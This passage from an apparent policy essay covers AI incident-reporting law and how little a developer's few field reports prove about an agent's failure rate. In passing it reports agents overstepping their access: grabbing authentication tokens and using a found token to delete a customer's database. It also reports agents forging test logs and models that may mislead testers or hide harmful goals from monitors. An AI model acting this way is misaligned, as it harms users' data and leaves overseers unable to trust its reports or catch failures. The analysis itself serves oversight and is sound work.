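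A privacy regulator would be the authority most likely to hear about the deletion. It would mainly want to know whose data was lost and what the firm was doing about it, and might never ask which model was involved.

The answers change if the firm delivers meals instead, the deleted records include allergies, and a customer is seriously injured by the wrong food. In Europe this could well be a serious incident, and the developer would have to report it under Article 55 once it knew its model was involved. In the American states, the injury might make the incident reportable if the deletion counted as loss of control of the model. It is hard to predict whether it would count when an agent has used permissions its user gave it. The product company still wouldn't have a statutory duty in either place to tell the developer.

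### Extending the duty beyond frontier developers

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law is an important step but leaves out too much. They object to defining risk by the computing power used in training, because it is a poor indicator of what an agent can do once someone gives it tools. A modest model with access to a live database can do more damage than an advanced one that can only write text. Matias and Zhang would also consider the agent's autonomy, setting and tools.

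They also want reporting to span the deployment supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model often can't observe what happens when others run it. As evidence that local models can be dangerous too, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads between computers) that adapted its strategy as it moved. The argument for reporting across the supply chain also applies to many models behind an API.

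Three other concerns are about the quality of the reports. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. They say the field lacks standards for reporting and analysing incidents. They also think the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, so they recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

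The case for requiring product companies to report as well is strong, but the kitchen-fitting firm's loss would still go unreported if New York kept its present definition of an incident. Changing who must report wouldn't help unless lawmakers also lowered the threshold for harm, and that would make the concern about the burden of reporting serious.

Industry representatives have mostly objected to inconsistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, says that differing state requirements could be especially costly for smaller businesses and might lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Businesses in Europe have also worried about reporting the same event twice. Taylor Wessing says the draft guidance reduces this duplication for high-risk systems in sectors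 with equivalent reporting rules, such as finance, where the AI Act duty would cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

Inconsistent definitions are a good reason to set a common standard, but not to exempt product companies. Over-reporting is a separate problem. Suppose a product company runs a million agent sessions a month and one in 5,000 destroys some data. A duty to report every loss would produce 200 reports a month from that company alone, many of them about files the user restored within minutes. If companies feared a large fine for failing to report a loss, they might report doubtful cases too, and officials could overlook the serious ones.

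Sending these reports to the model's developer instead of the state would avoid much of that. The duty could cover only confirmed losses that the user couldn't reverse, and require a short description, the model version and the request ID. The product company would have some extra work and might have to help a competitor. But the developer could look for the same behavior in other products, which neither the user nor a state office is well placed to do.

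The US Congress may limit the reporting duties that states can add. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective, but had not released the full revised text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even the original version would keep state rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state could therefore probably still require product companies to report, unless a court decided that a company that builds an agent around someone else's model is also a developer.

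## Judging what a developer's record of field reports shows

No law makes a product company pass complaints on to the model developer, so the developer may receive few reports about a model that fails often. This matters when the developer makes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use, and cites as evidence that customers have used the model or its predecessor widely and reported few problems.

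A developer's record of field reports is evidence of how well an agent works only to the extent that the developer would have heard about its failures. If a shop's agent rounds discounts down and nobody tells the developer, the developer's records look the same as if the discounts had been right.

### What a million quiet sessions can show

Let q be the chance that a failure reaches the developer's records in a form its staff can identify. That requires four things to happen, and the table gives each an invented probability.

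| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happened |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | 0.5 |
| That person reports it | 0.1 |
| Whoever receives the report forwards it to the model developer | 0.2 |
| The developer records enough detail to identify the failure | 0.3 |

Multiplying the four values gives q = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the developer would learn of three failures in every 1,000.

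Now suppose the model fails in a share p of sessions and customers run N independent sessions. Each session leads to an identifiable report with probability pq, so the chance of no reports at all is (1 − pq)^N, which is close to e^(−Npq) when pq is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, Npq must equal 3, and the bound is:

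p = 3/(Nq)

For a million sessions without a report and a q of 0.003, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(1,000,000 × 0.003), or 1 in 1,000, so as many as 1,000 of the sessions could have failed. If the developer saw every failure, q would be 1 and the bound would be 3 in a million. With a q of 0.003, the developer would need about 333 million sessions without a report to reach that lower figure.

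A developer with a few reports can use the same method but replace the 3 with about 4.7 for one report or 10.5 for five. Five identifiable reports from a million sessions would suggest a failure rate of around 1 in 600, with an upper bound of about 1 in 285.

The result depends heavily on q. If the true value were 0.0003, the bound for a million sessions without a report would be 1 in 100. If a product company never forwards complaints and its users have no other way to reach the developer, q is zero for those users, and a lack of reports from them tells the developer nothing about how often the agent fails, however many sessions they run.

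### Hidden failures and repeated failures

A single value of q can also be misleading, because people notice some failures much more easily than others. Suppose 1,000 sessions fail. In 100 of them the agent does something obvious, such as deleting a database, and q is 0.03. In the other 900 it does something harder to notice, such as rounding the discounts, and q is 0.0001. The average is 0.0031, almost the same as before, and the developer can expect about three reports, nearly all of them about the obvious failures.

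If the developer then fixes every obvious failure, the expected number of reports falls by 97%, but the number of failures falls by only 10%. Someone judging the model by its reports would think the problem was nearly solved. With no reports from a million sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 10,000 for obvious failures and 3 in 100 for hidden ones, so a safety case should give a separate figure for each kind. Any estimate of q based on known failures will probably be too high for hidden ones, because a failure has to be found before anyone can study how it was reported.

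Reports can also fall because a new model hides its mistakes better. Some of the complaints Al Hasan and Biswas collected were about agents that forged evidence such as test logs. An agent that forged evidence more convincingly would get fewer complaints.

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but one customer's sessions often share the same harness, instructions and kind of work. Suppose the million sessions come from 1,000 customers with 1,000 sessions each, and the failure occurs in all of a customer's sessions or in none. If each failed session independently has a 0.003 chance of producing a report, an affected customer will produce at least one about 95% of the time. The bound is then 3/(1,000 × 0.95), or about 3 in 1,000, which is about three times the earlier bound.

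The chances that each of a customer's failures gets reported are probably linked as well. If the shop's bookkeeper doesn't check discounts, a second wrong discount will go unnoticed like the first. In the extreme case, each customer has a single 0.003 chance of producing a report, however many of its sessions fail. The bound becomes 3/(1,000 × 0.003) = 1, so the developer couldn't rule out that the failure affects every customer. Most real records should fall between these cases, so an assessor needs to know how many customers and product companies the sessions came from.

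### Under-reporting in drug safety

Researchers in medicine have measured this kind of loss. In many countries, doctors and others can report suspected side effects to a spontaneous reporting system. Researchers can compare those reports with the results of a more thorough search, for example through hospital records.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed studies of under-reporting and expressed it as a percentage of the reactions that intensive data collection had detected. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites them for under-reporting "as high as 94%". It also attributes rates above 95% to them, so 94% is probably a typical figure and not the maximum. At 94%, each report represents about 17 reactions.

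Severe reactions can go unreported too. The later review cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national reporting system. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had their reactions reported. The studies covered different places and somewhat different conditions, but the gap is wide enough to make it risky to apply one hospital's rate to another.

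Reporting rates also vary by type of reaction. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, matched British hospital records with spontaneous reports from 1996 to 2000. Across 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. Under-reporting appeared less severe for fatal reactions, where the range was 7% to 168%. A figure above 100% means more reports than matching hospital episodes, so even the comparison data can miss cases.

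None of these figures is an estimate of q for AI agents, which could be higher or lower. A doctor who suspects a side effect has medical training and an official place to report it, while a shop owner may not know which company trained the model. But software can save a trace automatically, and a feedback button takes less effort than a medical form. The drug studies do show that under-reporting can be severe even in a field with established reporting systems, and that it can be measured with a second source of data.

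### Ways to estimate q

The forwarding and recording steps are the easiest to test. With the product company's permission, an assessor could send 200 complaints about planted failures through the company's normal support channel and count how many the model developer can later identify. With the invented chances of 0.2 and 0.3 for these steps, about 12 would arrive in usable form, giving an estimate of 6% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%.

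Testing whether users notice failures is harder, because nobody should deliberately put wrong discounts in a working shop. Volunteers could instead review an agent's work on copies of their own projects, knowing that some results contain errors. They would probably check more carefully than usual, so the test would tend to overestimate q.

Testing all four steps at once would be inefficient, since 1,000 planted failures would produce only about three reports. But a developer that tests the steps separately has to say clearly what each test covered. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview to say that its red-teaming (simulated attacks) had tested only one key component of a monitoring system.

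Well-designed surveys can help with the reporting step. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 62% of 132 health professionals said they had always reported the suspected reactions they knew about. The figure was 51% among people who had reported at least one reaction and 78% among those who had never reported any. Many in the second group had never recognized a suspected reaction, so they had never failed to report one. A survey about AI agents should therefore first ask whether the person has noticed a failure, and then what they did about the most recent one. It would still miss users who have never noticed their agent's mistakes.

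A third method is to compare reports with what an active search finds. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for a glaucoma drug and for artificial tears in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions an active study had found per 10,000 daily doses used.

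A model developer could begin by estimating q for its own product. Suppose it picks 2,000 sessions at random and asks the users, with their consent, to check the results two months later. If 40 sessions failed and the developer had already received reports of two of them, q is about 0.05, though an estimate based on two reports is very rough.

The developer could then compare its product with others that use the same model. If its product generates 50 reports per million sessions and the others generate five, q for the others is about a tenth as high, or 0.005. This assumes the true failure rates are equal, so the developer would have to compare similar tasks and use swap tests to adjust for the harness. It would also need to know how many sessions the other products ran, but Anthropic couldn't reliably group API requests into sessions in its usage study.

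### Deployment history in published safety documents

Anthropic has changed how it uses deployment history in its risk reports. In its October 2025 pilot report, the company excluded most of the evidence gathered after Claude Opus 4's release because it wanted an analysis that would readily apply to later models (Anthropic, 2025).

By early 2026, deployment history was part of Anthropic's main argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to consistently pursue harmful goals. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) for February reasons that customers had used its earlier models widely, including for relatively high-stakes work, and that Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs if any of those models had consistently pursued such goals. It had seen none, and Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

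This is a better argument than a general claim about few complaints, because a consistent goal should show up in many sessions. At the invented q of 0.003, a model that acted on such a goal in one session out of 1,000 would generate about 3,000 identifiable reports per billion sessions. But a model with a harmful goal might also try to hide it, which would lower q. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could avoid detection for many months after release, but considers this very unlikely for current models without earlier failures that would have revealed the risk. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes such as the wrong discount, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does.

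Anthropic says its argument depends on "significant visibility" into how people used the earlier model. But elsewhere in the report it says it is much less able to monitor other organizations' deployments than its own, and has limited visibility into government use. These statements are compatible, but most use of the model presumably happens outside Anthropic, where the company has less visibility.

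An assessor therefore can't apply the detection chance for sessions inside the company to sessions outside it. Suppose there are 1 million inside sessions with a detection chance (q) of 0.3, and 100 million outside sessions with a q of 0.003. If the failure rate is the same in both places, N × q is 300,000 for each group, so the bound on that rate is 3/600,000, or 5 in a million. Applying the inside q to all 101 million sessions would give a bound of about 1 in 10 million, which is 50 times too low.

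In the passage that argues from earlier models, Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or list the access routes, though it refers to an appendix for more detail. The report's discussion of risks distinguishes Anthropic's own use from use by other AI developers and governments. To judge field reports, an assessor would need a finer breakdown, because a failure in Claude Code is much more likely to reach Anthropic than one on Amazon Bedrock.

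Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August again includes experience with earlier models as one of four claims supporting the conclusion that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Misalignment here means that a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic assesses external use separately and considers catastrophic harm from it less likely than from internal use. However, it rates the risk from external use as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", while it rates two of the threats from internal use as "likely" to be mitigated.

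A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 connects the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The blog post also reports that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. If a developer cites a lack of alerts as evidence, an assessor should check that the alerting system was working the whole time.

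The August report also supports the rating for a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". A reader checking the deployment evidence behind that rating has to go back to the August report and ask how far experience with older models applies to Opus 5.5.

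Outside testing doesn't settle that question. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. It tested mainly whether the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

OpenAI published guidelines on September 29 for the reinforcement learning stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, so they don't include advice on how an assessor should weigh customers' reports. Their recommendation to store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter would still help with later investigations.

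In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. An assessor should ask which external settings are not monitored, and what the monitors look for in the others.

### What field evidence finds that tests miss

A developer could rightly reply that field evidence is useful even if it is incomplete, because users do things that testers don't think of. A confirmed failure counts as evidence even without an estimate of q, because it proves that the failure can happen. Sessions with no reported failure, even a million of them, can only limit how often it happens.

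OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and used them to design new tests. It also improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

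Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its alignment tests now include "scenarios modeled on real incidents", but that the testing still has limits.

In the February report, Anthropic also says that Opus 4.6 had aggressively acquired authentication tokens during an internal pilot. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database two months later ran the same model in Cursor and used a token it had found. The same tendency may or may not explain both cases. Anthropic had changed Claude Code to reduce the model's excess initiative, but that wouldn't protect Cursor's users unless Cursor made a similar change.

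These examples favor small deployments that the developer watches closely. With a q of 0.3, 10,000 quiet sessions give the same bound as a million with a q of 0.003, because N × q is 3,000 in both cases. The smaller deployment also exposes fewer people to harm. But a developer's staff may never do the kind of work customers do, such as fixing a shop's discounts, so wider use can still uncover failures the pilot missed.

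### Questions for an assessor

Before accepting a claim of wide use with few reported problems, an assessor should put these questions to the developer:

- How many sessions came through each access route, and from how many customers and product companies? If the developer counted API requests, how did it convert them into sessions?
- Which failures does the claim cover, and how would a user have noticed one?
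- What happens to a complaint that a user sends to another company's product, and has anyone tested that route with planted complaints?
- How many complaints did the developer receive before it removed duplicates, unclear reports and cases it blamed on the harness? A record with few confirmed failures may have started with thousands of complaints.
- Did monitoring and logging work for the whole period, and on which routes?
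- How old are the sessions? The bookkeeper took 45 days to notice the wrong discounts, so last month's sessions may still produce complaints.
- If the record belongs to an earlier model, what has changed in the training, the capabilities and the tools that customers connect to it?
- What range of values for q does the developer consider plausible, and does its conclusion still hold at the lowest one?

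If the developer can't give a defensible range for q, it can still use its field reports to show which failures have happened and how it responded, but it shouldn't use the lack of reports to support a numerical limit on the failure rate.
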